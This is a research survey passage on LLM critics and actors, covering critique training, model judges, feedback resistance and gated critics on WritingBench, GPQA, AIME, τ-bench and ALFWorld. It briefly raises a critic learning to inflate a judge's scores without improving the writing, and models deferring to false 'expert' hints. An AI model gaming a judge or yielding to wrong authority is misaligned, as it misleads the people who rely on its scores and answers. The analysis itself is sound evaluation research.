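The second comparison has a more awkward problem. The draft always came from the smaller actor, and a larger model that rewrites a smaller model's draft will probably improve it with or without a critique. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. When Gemini Flash was asked to review and improve GPT-4o-mini's answers to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash did slightly better without those drafts, scoring 89.9% when it answered the questions directly and 90.4% when the draft was a meaningless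 placeholder.

Ning and colleagues found that the stronger model scored significantly lower on programming problems when it started from the weaker model's draft than when it started from an empty stub of code. When they swapped the roles, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker model on programming and, for the most part, on the science questions.

Some of the larger actors' advantage on WritingBench may therefore come from rewriting the draft independently of the critique. Their higher adherence scores show that they did more of what the critiques asked, which is evidence that such rewriting doesn't explain the whole advantage. Measuring its contribution would require another arm in which the larger actor revises the small model's draft without a critique.

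### Critiques the actor cannot carry out

In the first two rows of the table, the better-rated critiques led to lower adherence. Kim and colleagues examined individual cases to find out why. In one, the actor had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8-billion-parameter critic's feedback to the 8-billion-parameter actor was to add a former rival, connect calligraphy with freedom, and show in the ending what the hero's journey meant to other people. The revision included most of these changes and scored 8.75 for adherence.

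The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all worked together. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33. The same actor highlighted a few of the symbols and made one exchange of dialogue subtler, but did not connect the rival to the climax. Its revision scored 3.50 for adherence.

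The pattern was the same for a love poem. The smaller critic flagged specific lines and metaphors, and the actor fixed them. The larger critic asked for the poem to be restructured into 12 to 14 lines that progressed through the seasons, but the actor wrote 17 lines without the progression. For a comparison of two pairs of earphones, the larger critic asked for exact charging figures, which the actor may not have had.

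Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that small critics are better in general. They picked these cases to show the pattern, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. But the mechanism is plausible. In terms of the break-even formula, a stronger critic may raise detection and lower repair at the same time.

An actor's weakness matters less if the repair is small and specific. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted single errors in good answers, such as a database command that deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback about the error. Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, went from 86.3% to 95.6%.

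Here the weaker actor gained far more, which seems to contradict the WritingBench result. Much of the difference is room for improvement. Feedback removed about 61% of the errors that Qwen3-8B had missed on its own and about 68% of those that Gemini had missed, so the stronger actor still made slightly better use of it. (The feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it was always right about what was wrong.)

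### Rewarding critiques that the actor can use

If the value of a critique depends on which actor carries it out, a critic can learn to write for one particular actor. Kim and colleagues train a critic to do this with a reward they call TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). One training step works as follows.

1. The actor writes a draft.
2. The critic writes four different critiques of it.
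3. The actor revises the draft four times, once with each critique.
4. A judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together. It scores whether the critique is sound, whether the actor followed it, whether the revision improved on the point the critique raised, and whether everything stayed true to the task.
5. The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and this score alone is the critic's reward.

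Training uses GRPO, so each reward counts only relative to the others in its group. All four critiques share a draft and an actor, so an easy task or a capable actor can't make one critique look better than another.

The judge reads everything together to avoid rewarding critiques that didn't help. A judge given only the critique can reward advice that the actor can't follow, as in the martial-arts story, while one given only the two versions of the text can reward an empty critique because the actor happened to improve the text anyway. Kim and colleagues trained critics with each of these simpler rewards for comparison.

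They then tested the critics on Qwen3-8B, an actor they had not trained. They also added controls in which the actor revised with no critique, with generic advice, or with a critique of a different text. The drafts scored 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to the same 8B actor | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
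| TAIScore critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Prompted gpt-oss-120B critic | +1.49 |
| 8B critic trained on critique quality | +1.90 |
| 8B critic trained on the outcome | +2.11 |
| 8B critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

A second attempt alone produced about a third of the best critic's gain. The remaining 1.8 points came from comments specific to the text being revised, since the same critic's comments on the wrong text led to worse results than no comments. The prompted 120-billion-parameter critic added only half a point beyond the gain from a second attempt.

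All three trained 8B critics, including the one whose reward ignored the actor, beat a prompted critic fifteen times their size, so training of any of these kinds mattered more than size. The table omits the 8B critic before training. It probably did no better than the prompted 120B model, but the two belong to different model families and the experiment doesn't show this.

### Training the actor as well

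In the second half of the method, Kim and colleagues train the actor on its own revisions. They keep the revisions that a judge prefers to the original drafts and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the actor more likely to write the revision and less likely to write the draft. They then train the critic again on the improved actor. After three rounds, the actor's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

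This number is the score of the actor's first drafts after training, with no critic present, so it can't be compared with the revision gains in the last table. Only part of the improvement depends on the TAIScore critic. Training on revisions guided by the prompted 120B critic brought the actor to 75.41, about 70% of the way to the final score. Using a TAIScore critic that was not retrained as the actor improved brought it to 75.96, and alternating the training of the two added the last 0.76 points. No arm trained the actor on revisions it had made without a critique, so the second-attempt effect can't be separated from the rest of the gain.

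The best evidence for fitting the critic to the actor comes from a further test of three critics that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but were each trained with a different actor. Each critic then supplied the revisions for training Qwen3-8B.

| Critic trained with | WritingBench score of Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 75.96 |

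The prompted 120B critic scored 75.41, between the last two results. In this test, the small critic beat the large one only when it had trained with the actor it would critique.

### How far to trust the judges

Model judges produced nearly all the measurements in this work. The same gpt-oss-120B model scored the critiques, supplied the reward and chose the revisions for DPO, while the benchmarks used their own evaluators. A critic trained this way could learn to raise the judge's scores without improving the writing.

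To check the first judge's results, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 independently score 800 of the revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. Its top choice matched the first judge's on 89.5% of the tasks, but ties inflate this figure because sharing any one of the revisions tied for first counted as a match. When both judges had a strict preference between two revisions, they agreed 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

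Three students also compared texts without knowing which system had written them. On 50 tasks, the majority preferred the TAIScore-trained actor's text 42 times and the original actor's 3 times. Against the actor trained with the 120B critic, the count was 35 to 7. The sample is small, but both margins are large.

Judges in critique experiments can fail to prefer a revision that fixed an error over one that did not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the planted error and the revision without feedback had not, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two without seeing the feedback. It preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The rates were lower for complaints from real conversations, at 54% and 34%, though there human annotators often disagreed with the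 model about whether a revision had solved the problem.

A judge of this kind would undervalue a critique that leads to one precise repair, and overvalue general polish. WritingBench's evaluator isn't given the critique either. If it has the same weakness, the gains from larger critics may look small partly because the evaluator misses precise repairs. The TAIScore judge is given the critique, which can direct it to the relevant changes, but it might then credit a change just because the critic recommended it.

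### Weak critics for stronger reasoners

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, test a weak critic with a strong actor, the pairing that matters most for supervision. They argue that a critic can help without solving the problem or even finding the error. It may be enough to give a hint that doesn't mislead, such as noting that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs a check, because the actor can work out the rest from its own knowledge.

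Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised Phi-4, with 14 billion, on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about features such as format and length. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Working alone, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of the AIME problems and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%.

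To find out how much the quality of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues also attached a single critique to all of the actor's answers to the same question. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one (if the run contained such critiques), and the "random" one could be any critique. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with one final answer and then with sixteen, of which only one needs to be correct.

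| | GPQA, 1 / 16 answers | IFEval, 1 / 16 answers | AIME, 1 / 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 50.5 / 83.8 | 61.6 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 86.7 |
| Weak critic | 52.0 / 90.4 | 72.1 / 90.8 | 75.0 / 90.0 |
| Best critique reused | 51.5 / 92.4 | 73.8 / 90.9 | – |
| Random critique reused | 52.0 / 87.4 | 71.3 / 88.5 | – |
| Worst critique reused | 51.5 / 83.3 | 68.3 / 88.0 | – |

With a single answer, which is what most users get, the gain is about three questions out of 198 on GPQA and two problems out of 60 on the AIME, from 43 to 45. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance. The only large gain is 10.5 points on IFEval.

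The IFEval result has an odd feature, however. Even the worst critiques gave 68.29%, against 61.61% without revision. A critique chosen for having ruined an answer still delivered almost two thirds of the benefit. Jin and colleagues conclude that good critiques carry over from one answer to another. A simpler explanation is that the actor does better when it reads the instructions a second time with its own answer in front of it, whatever the critic has written. None of their arms revises without a critique, so the experiment can't separate the two. (The "worst" critiques may also be better than their name, because a sound critique will sometimes coincide with a broken answer.)

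The single-answer figures also don't fit the method as described. A run with one answer would contain only one critique, so the best, random and worst conditions should be identical, but on IFEval they differ by more than five points. The researchers must have computed these figures in a way that the description leaves out.

The sixteen-answer figures look more impressive, but they have a different weakness. Someone has to know which of the sixteen answers is right, and spoiling one correct answer doesn't lower the score as long as another remains. On multiple-choice questions, this rewards variety. Random guessing among four options would include the right one within sixteen tries 99% of the time. A critique that made the actor vary its choices would therefore raise the score even if it taught the actor nothing.

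Revision also uses the strong model twice for each final answer. Matching the number of strong-model answers changes the result on two of the three benchmarks. On the AIME, four fresh answers did as well as two revised ones (81.7% each), and sixteen fresh answers did slightly better than eight revised ones (86.7% against 85.0%). On GPQA, fresh answers did better at small budgets, and revision overtook them only at eight revised answers against sixteen fresh ones. On IFEval, revision did better at every budget. The comparison is a little unfair to revision, because multiple fresh answers require a selection step that a single revised answer doesn't need.

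*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about weak critics. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their answers after reading each other's, and a model improved only when the other was stronger, and only at the first revision. Because the models exchanged answers rather than critiques, this doesn't refute Jin and colleagues, who argue that a weak model may give useful comments even where its answers are useless. But we would expect this result if most of the help from a second model comes from its solution.

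### Teaching the actor to do without the critic

Jin and colleagues then build the critiques into the actor with a method they call on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). The strong model writes eight answers to each training question, the weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it. A filter keeps a critique if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

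Training then compares two versions of the strong model as they read through its original answer. The teacher is a frozen copy that has the critique in its prompt, and the student has only the question. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a critique *f*, the loss is

Σₜ KL( student(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ teacher(· | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the two versions' predictions for the next word at position *t*. Reducing the loss moves the student's predictions towards those the model would make with the critique. After each round, the model writes new answers with new mistakes, and the weak critic comments on those.

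On IFEval, average accuracy over eight answers rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Picking the best of ten measurements on the test questions themselves makes the gain look larger than it would be in use. The experiment includes no comparison with another method on these questions, so it doesn't show that critiques beat simpler training.

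A bigger difficulty is that the filter checks every revised answer against the truth, although Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to supervise models whose answers are too hard for the supervisor to check. A program can test IFEval's rules and GPQA has an answer key, but the problems that motivate the work have neither. If correct answers are available, one could also reward the actor directly for getting them right. The experiment shows only that a weak critic can be useful together with an oracle.

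### When the critic knows the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an actor improves when the critic is as good as it could be. (Despite the similar surnames, this is not the study with the airline critic.) The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. The critic explained each mistake without revealing the final answer, and a filter masked the answer if the critic included it by accident. The actors were three Llama models from 2024 and 2025 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. Each actor had up to ten rounds of feedback and revised only its wrong answers.

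The critic's advantage here is information, since GPT-4.1 mini was not obviously better at math than Claude. Detailed explanations raised Llama-4-Maverick's final score by 26.7 points on the 2024 AIME, to 73.3%, and by 10.6 points on GPQA, to 96.5%, compared with feedback that only marked the answer wrong.

But every actor levelled off, usually after two to four rounds, below the score it would have reached by absorbing all the correct feedback. The best were still 15–25% short of that ceiling on the AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that Claude never solved and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to the actor's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to bad feedback, which a critic can give even when it has the solution. The 100% figures come from small numbers of problems, as the 2024 AIME has only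 30.

*Feedback Friction* calls this "feedback resistance", but the label covers two failures. Sometimes the actor may be unable to do what the critique asks, like the small model with the martial-arts story. Multiplication in base sixteen looks like such a case, since no model got past 20% in ten rounds.

The actors' lack of ability can't explain the multiple-choice results, though. GPQA questions have four options, so an actor that ruled out each rejected option would be right by the fourth try. Llama-4-Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, reached about 86% accuracy after up to ten tries. On similar questions, models often repeated the same one or two options no matter how many times they were told these were wrong. Making the answers more random made little difference. Discarding every answer the model had already tried helped more, but all the actors still fell short of the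 ceiling.

The researchers could not find the cause. Neither an actor's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted where it would get stuck, and different models got stuck on different questions. The wrong answers in the prompt may contribute. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message were added to the prompt, all six models became more likely to write the same call again, and on 19% of items they reproduced it exactly. Most of the effect came from the failed call, and little from the error message. Whether larger models do the same on mathematics problems is an open question.

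Newer models still have this problem, though to very different degrees. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five tries, with feedback after each failure, and compared this with five independent tries. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, the gap between the best and worst actor shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 when they could read the evaluator's report. On HumanEval Pro, a set of programming problems, reports on the failed tests widened the gap from 10.8 points to 51.7, as actors that had scored similarly made very different use of the same kind of feedback.

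Yen and colleagues also found that an actor could address every point in the feedback and still fail because its revision broke requirements that its previous attempt had met. A single right-or-wrong score doesn't show this kind of failure. Some models handed in the same attempt again.

### When the critique is wrong

An actor that resists good advice may still follow bad advice. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model at three stages of its training by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model dropped 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, telling the model it was wrong lowered its score by 3.2–3.7 points at the first stage and by 8.7–9.2 points at the last, after preference training. Telling the model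 it was right raised its score by less than one point.

By the break-even formula, feedback with these rates harms any actor that is right more than about 17–22% of the time, and this actor was right 28–41% of the time. A bare "wrong" is much less informative than a critique, and a reasoned objection might do more good or more damage.

The apparent source of a claim also affects how often a model adopts it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a false hint. The four models they tested switched to a wrong option 41.1% of the time when the hint attributed it to an expert, compared with 12.5% when the hint attributed the same option to a majority. The hint contained no argument, so this tests deference more than response to criticism. But critic prompts often begin by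 describing the critic as an expert reviewer, and an actor that is also given this description may follow the critic's false alarms more readily.

An actor can be both stubborn and deferential because the two habits show up on different questions. *Feedback Friction* covers the questions that an actor keeps getting wrong, where it needs to find one particular answer and may not be able to. The false verdicts cause harm on questions that the actor had right, where almost any change makes the answer worse. An actor can therefore be quick to give up an answer and still be slow to reach a better one. As the actor improves, more of its answers are right, so a critic that raises many false alarms will more often lead it to abandon a correct one.

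## Swapping the critic in agent tasks

An agent's run has many steps, so its designer has to choose when the critic comments as well as which model to use as the critic. Two experiments from 2026 vary the critic in such runs. One pairs a strong commercial actor with several critics. The other pairs a small open actor with critics of different sizes, but calls them only when the actor's uncertainty seems high.

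### Four critics for one commercial actor

Jiang and colleagues at Amazon kept Claude 4 Sonnet as the actor and tried four critics: Claude 4 Sonnet itself, and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model as a critic. On τ-bench, each critic checked proposed database changes against the written policy. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs per task.

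| Critic | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.56 | 50.40 | 59.98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.70 | 49.20 | 60.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.17 | 52.80 | 62.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.56 | 52.80 | 63.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.52 | 54.00 | 65.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.52 | 54.40 | 65.46 |

They ran the same comparison on UserBench, where the agent plans a trip for a simulated traveller. Each task covers two choices, such as a flight and an apartment. The traveller only hints at what she wants, so the agent has to ask questions to work out her preferences, then recommend one option for each choice. The cheapest option that meets all her preferences earns 1 point, a suitable but more expensive one earns 0.8, and anything else earns nothing. The traveller has two hidden preferences per choice in T-22 tasks, three in T-33 and four in T-44. The critic steps in when the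 agent is about to recommend an option, and it sees the conversation and the full list of options. Scores here are out of 100.

| Critic | T-22 | T-33 | T-44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.80 | 31.43 | 29.07 | 32.77 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.46 | 33.84 | 28.60 | 34.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.59 | 31.97 | 32.24 | 35.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.56 | 35.66 | 34.72 | 37.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.74 | 36.11 | 34.66 | 38.84 |
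| Qwen3-8B, trained | 46.53 | 41.61 | 37.13 | 41.76 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger critics did better on average. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters added 2.8 points on τ-bench and 3.2 on UserBench. But Claude, presumably the most capable of the four models, had the lowest average of the four critics on both benchmarks, and results on airline tasks and T-44 were slightly worse with Claude as critic than with no critic. The Qwen3 models' solo scores are missing, but xLAM-2-70b-fc-r, an open 70-billion-parameter model trained for conversations of this kind, scored 56.2% on τ-bench by itself, below Claude's 60.0%. The Qwen3 models, which are less than half its size and lack that training, were very probably weaker than Claude too.

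The averages make the τ-bench results look more reliable than they are, because they give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks. The airline success rates work out to 126 of 250 runs without a critic, 123 with Claude, 132 with each of the smaller Qwen3 critics and 135 with the largest. If the runs are independent, the difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 11 runs, so chance could explain all of these differences. The retail evidence is stronger, since the 32-billion-parameter critic raised the count from 400 to 440 of 575 runs, where the standard error is about 15. The retail counts for Claude and Qwen3-8B, 418 and 423, are too close to tell apart, so the case that Qwen3-8B is the better critic depends mostly on UserBench, where it did better in all three settings.

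### Why Claude may have been a poor critic of Claude

Claude was the most capable critic, came from a different family than the others, and was the only one reviewing its own proposals. Self-review could account for the result, since Lu and colleagues found that good problem-solvers tend to accept their own wrong answers. Separating these explanations would require another frontier model to criticise Claude, or a Qwen3 critic to review a Qwen3 actor.

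The prompt may also have suited some critics better than others. Jiang and colleagues adapted CRITIC, a self-critique method from 2024, as a baseline. Claude saw worked examples of good critiques before reviewing its own action. It reviewed at the same points in the conversation as the other critics and revised at most once. Claude averaged 61.31% on τ-bench and 36.19 on UserBench with these examples, compared with 60.95% and 34.30 with the ordinary critic prompt. With the examples, it also did better than Qwen3-4B on UserBench. A better prompt might close more of the gap.

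The results also don't include the rates of fixes and breaks, or how often each critic objected, so we can't tell whether Claude approved too many bad actions or blocked too many good ones. A stricter prompt might help if Claude was too lenient, but would make things worse if it raised too many false alarms.

Nor did any arm ask the actor to reconsider its action without a critique. In the writing experiment by Kim and colleagues, a second attempt alone produced about a third of the best critic's gain. Something similar may have happened here, though it can't explain why larger Qwen3 critics helped more, because the actor got its second look with all of them. (Having Claude write out its reasoning before each action, with no critic, gave 60.85% on τ-bench, practically the same as using it as its own critic.)

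### Turning conversations into critic training data

A critic needs examples of feedback to the assistant, but most collections of customer-service conversations only show how the assistant should reply to the customer. Jiang and colleagues use five steps to turn ordinary conversations into examples of feedback.

1. They take a conversation in which some assistant succeeded, and have a language model infer what the customer wanted and what would count as success.
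2. Claude attempts each of these tasks five times without a critic. They keep the tasks on which it fails at least twice.
3. Claude tries the hard tasks another five times, now with the untrained Qwen3-8B as its critic.
4. They keep the runs that succeed and in which the critic objected to at least one action.
5. Every point in those runs at which the critic commented becomes a training example. The input is the conversation and the proposed action, and the target is what the critic wrote.

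The critic learns from its own comments, with no stronger model to imitate, so training can make it more consistent but can't easily teach it an objection that it never raises. Step 4 selects whole runs by their true outcome and doesn't check whether each comment was sound, so a needless objection that did no lasting harm stays in the data.

Selecting hard tasks also affects how often the critic learns to object. In the airline data, 713 of 2,363 comments (30%) are objections, compared with 1,709 of 2,122 (81%) on UserBench. A critic that rejects four in five recommendations may suit an actor that scores 33 out of 100, but it could do a lot of damage if paired with a newer actor that is usually right.

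Training raised the average by 2.3 points on τ-bench and 3.8 on UserBench. On τ-bench, the results for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic and the untrained 32-billion-parameter one differed by one run out of 825. On UserBench, the trained critic was 2.9 points ahead. Training the small critic therefore helped at least as much as quadrupling its size.

The gain may not reflect a general skill at criticism. Jiang and colleagues trained separate critics for airline and retail tasks. They trained the UserBench critic on that benchmark's own training tasks, so the critic may have learned how these simulated travellers hint at their preferences. They didn't test any critic outside its own domain. They also tried several learning rates and between 5 and 15 passes through the data, but don't say how they chose the final version. If they used the test tasks to choose, the gain is somewhat inflated.

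A retail example shows that the trained critic could suggest a new approach as well as enforce rules. A customer had ordered five items for $1,166.98, but her credit card had only $1,131 left and the shop didn't allow payment with two cards. Claude wrongly concluded that it couldn't remove single items from the order, and suggested cancelling everything or changing the payment method. The critic objected that Claude was giving up too early and should look for cheaper versions of the items. Claude then did the searching and the arithmetic, and found a cheaper camera, lamp and T-shirt that brought the total to $1,130.85.

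### Calling the critic when the actor is unsure

Jiang and colleagues call the critic when an action would have consequences. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) instead call it when the actor is uncertain. The gate in their method, SAG (self-improving agent with gated critique), is the rule that decides when to call the critic.

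Their main test is ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, with tasks such as putting two pillows on a sofa. At each step, the game lists the available actions. After the actor writes its reasoning, the software calculates how likely the actor is to write each listed action, averaging over the action's words so that longer actions aren't at a disadvantage. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives a probability *q*(*a*) for each action *a*.

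The gate uses two measures of doubt. One is the normalised entropy of the probabilities over the *n* available actions,

*H* = −Σ *q*(*a*) log *q*(*a*) / log *n*,

which is 0 when the actor puts all its probability on one action and 1 when it spreads it evenly. The other is the margin *m* = log *q*(best action) − log *q*(second-best action). The gate's score is *H*, plus 1 if *m* is below 0.2, and it calls the critic when the score is above 0.4. In effect, the critic steps in if the probabilities are widely spread or if the top two actions are nearly tied. Both checks are useful. An actor with 32 available actions that is split evenly between two of them has an *H* of only 0.2, but the tie still triggers a call.

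In the pillow game, the actor reached the sofa with the first pillow and was uncertain about its next action. *H* was 0.20 and *m* was 0.06, so the score was 1.20. The critic told the actor to put the pillow down before looking for the second one, and the game carried out that action.

Park and colleagues justify the gate by the value of information, the idea that advice is worth buying only if the expected improvement exceeds its price. Let *e* be the chance that the actor's next action is wrong, *ρ* the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, *γ* the average gain from a correction, and *c* the cost of a call in the same units as the gain. The expected gain is then about *ργe*, so the agent should call the critic when

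*e* > *c* / (*ργ*).

Suppose the critic corrects half of the wrong actions, each correction raises the chance of finishing the task by 20 percentage points, and a call to the critic is worth making only if it raises that chance by more than one point on average. The agent should then call the critic whenever the chance that its action is wrong is above 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 10%.

This rule leaves out false alarms. If calls were free, it would recommend calling the critic at every step, however poor the critic. Let *β* be the chance that the critic replaces a right action with a worse one, and *λ* the average loss when it does. The condition becomes

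*e* > (*c* + *βλ*) / (*ργ* + *βλ*).

If the critic in the example spoils 10% of right actions, losing 20 points each time, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. It would be about 17% even if calls were free. The same break-even condition applies here, but to one step instead of a whole attempt.

In practice, Park and colleagues set the two thresholds by hand and use the actor's doubt as a stand-in for *e*, instead of having the gate estimate any of these quantities. If *q* accurately measured which action is right, a margin of 0.2 would mean that the runner-up is the right action about 45% of the time, assuming that one of the top two is right. A language model's probabilities may not be that accurate. In a check on 178 decisions in BabyAI, a grid game, the actor's preferred move differed from a planning program's in 17.8% of the decisions with the lowest gate scores and 45.5% of those with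 the highest. The score tracks disagreement, but the gate will miss many questionable moves that the actor makes with confidence.

The method also needs a list of actions and access to the actor's probabilities. An airline agent writes free text, and a commercial model may not expose its probabilities, so Jiang and colleagues could not simply have added this gate to Claude. Other designs use different signals. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the agent states its own confidence, and if this is too low, it answers again after a prompt that repeats its stated concerns. In one of their set-ups, Polezhaev and colleagues let the agent itself ask for advice. DIAL, one of the methods that *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) re-implements, trains a simple classifier to predict whether stepping in will help. This prediction is closer to the value of information than uncertainty is,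 because the classifier can learn to leave the actor alone where advice tends to do harm.

All of these triggers need some tuning. *StepGuard* (2026) found that an oversensitive trigger makes web-browsing agents reconsider even when they are fairly confident, while an insensitive one barely changes their performance. In ALFWorld, raising the score threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered success from 78.3% to 66.1%. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised success only to 79.0% and used about a third more text.

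### Critics of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters

Park and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, on 134 ALFWorld games. The table shows the percentage of games won by the 7-billion-parameter actor with each critic, and by actors of other sizes with a critic of the same size.

| Actor | Critic | Without critic | With gated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3B | 21.6 | 69.4 |
| 7B | 3B | 25.4 | 76.9 |
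| 7B | 7B | 25.4 | 78.3 |
| 7B | 14B | 25.4 | 82.1 |
| 14B | 14B | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| 32B | 32B | 79.1 | 87.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter actor, having a critic mattered far more than the critic's size. The smallest critic added 51.5 points, and replacing it with the largest added another 5.2. That 5.2-point difference is seven games out of 134, about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that larger critics help more than smaller ones.

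The 3-billion-parameter critic is weaker than this actor by size, but their solo scores are only about five games apart. Together they win about three quarters of their games, although each loses about that share alone. The 14-billion-parameter model wins 77.2% of games alone but was barely more useful as a critic than the 3-billion-parameter model, so a model's solo score was a poor guide to its value in this role.

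But the critic's role is unusual because the actor doesn't revise anything. When the gate calls the critic, it names an action and the game executes it. If the critic's answer isn't on the list, the game uses the actor's first choice. Using a larger critic therefore means that a larger model chooses the doubtful moves. This avoids the problem Kim and colleagues found, that some critiques were too ambitious for the actor to carry out, so the result doesn't show that a small actor can use a strong critic's comments.

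The critic's instructions may explain the gain from the 3-billion-parameter critic, which can't come from a better player taking over. They tell the critic to check that the object matches the task and that the agent hasn't already searched the same place or repeated a failed action, while the actor's prompt has no such checklist. If the 7-billion-parameter actor loses mainly because it repeats itself, even a weak model that checks for repetition could turn many losses into wins. The jump from 25.4% with the 7-billion-parameter actor to 77.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one also suggests that one particular weakness causes many of the losses. Adding the critic's checklist to the actor's prompt would be a useful control.

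The size of the gain also depends on the actor. With a critic of the same model type, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.5% to 63.0% in ALFWorld and Mistral-7B from 30.6% to 53.2%. These gains of 11.5 and 22.6 points are much smaller than the 53.7 points that Park and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B.

### How much comes from learning during the test

After every ten games won, Park and colleagues also retrain the actor to choose the actions from its successful games, including those the critic chose. Later games use the retrained actor, and no game counts twice in the main score. A better critic can therefore help both by choosing better actions in the current game and by producing more wins for the actor to learn from.

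Results from three of their tests allow a rough separation of these effects for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Fixed actor | Actor that learns between games |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Gated 7B critic | 72.3% | 78.3% |

The critic provides nearly all of the gain even when the actor does no learning. With a fixed actor, about three calls to the critic per game raised success by 47.7 points. After learning from games played with the critic, the actor won 80.3% of games with the critic available and made only 1.18 calls per game. Without the critic, it won 45.7%, and 43.4% on 140 separate games. The actor had learned some of the critic's skill but still needed its help to reach the higher score.

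The comparison of critic sizes did not hold the actor fixed, so some of the 5.2-point difference between the 3- and 14-billion-parameter critics could come from the actor's learning.

### At every step or only at some

Park and colleagues also removed the gate and called the critic at every step. In the table, the actor and critic are always the same size, and the success rates are in percent.

| Task and model size | No critic | Every step | Gated | Calls per run, every step / gated |
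|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld 3B | 21.6 | 59.0 | 69.4 | 15.1 / 3.2 |
| ALFWorld 7B | 25.4 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 14.7 / 2.6 |
| ALFWorld 14B | 77.2 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 13.3 / 2.3 |
| ALFWorld 32B | 79.1 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 13.2 / 2.1 |
| BabyAI 3B | 34.0 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 10.3 / 3.3 |
| BabyAI 7B | 38.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 10.1 / 2.8 |
| BabyAI 14B | 53.3 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 8.5 / 2.6 |
| BabyAI 32B | 61.7 | 86.2 | 82.8 | 8.4 / 2.3 |
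| WebShop 3B | 10.9 | 25.7 | 34.2 | 6.8 / 2.3 |
| WebShop 7B | 13.2 | 33.2 | 37.0 | 6.5 / 2.2 |
| WebShop 14B | 18.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | 5.9 / 1.8 |
| WebShop 32B | 25.3 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 5.7 / 1.6 |

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. Calling the critic at every step worked better than using no critic on all three tasks and at every size, so the harm that builds up over a long run, as in the earlier example with 20 comments, was evidently smaller than the benefit.

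The gate did better still in eleven of the twelve rows, and it used far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). In ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter pair processed about 56,000 tokens per game with the gate and 273,000 without it. The actor by itself used 55,000, so the gated critic added very little to the total, partly because the agent finished its successful games in fewer steps.

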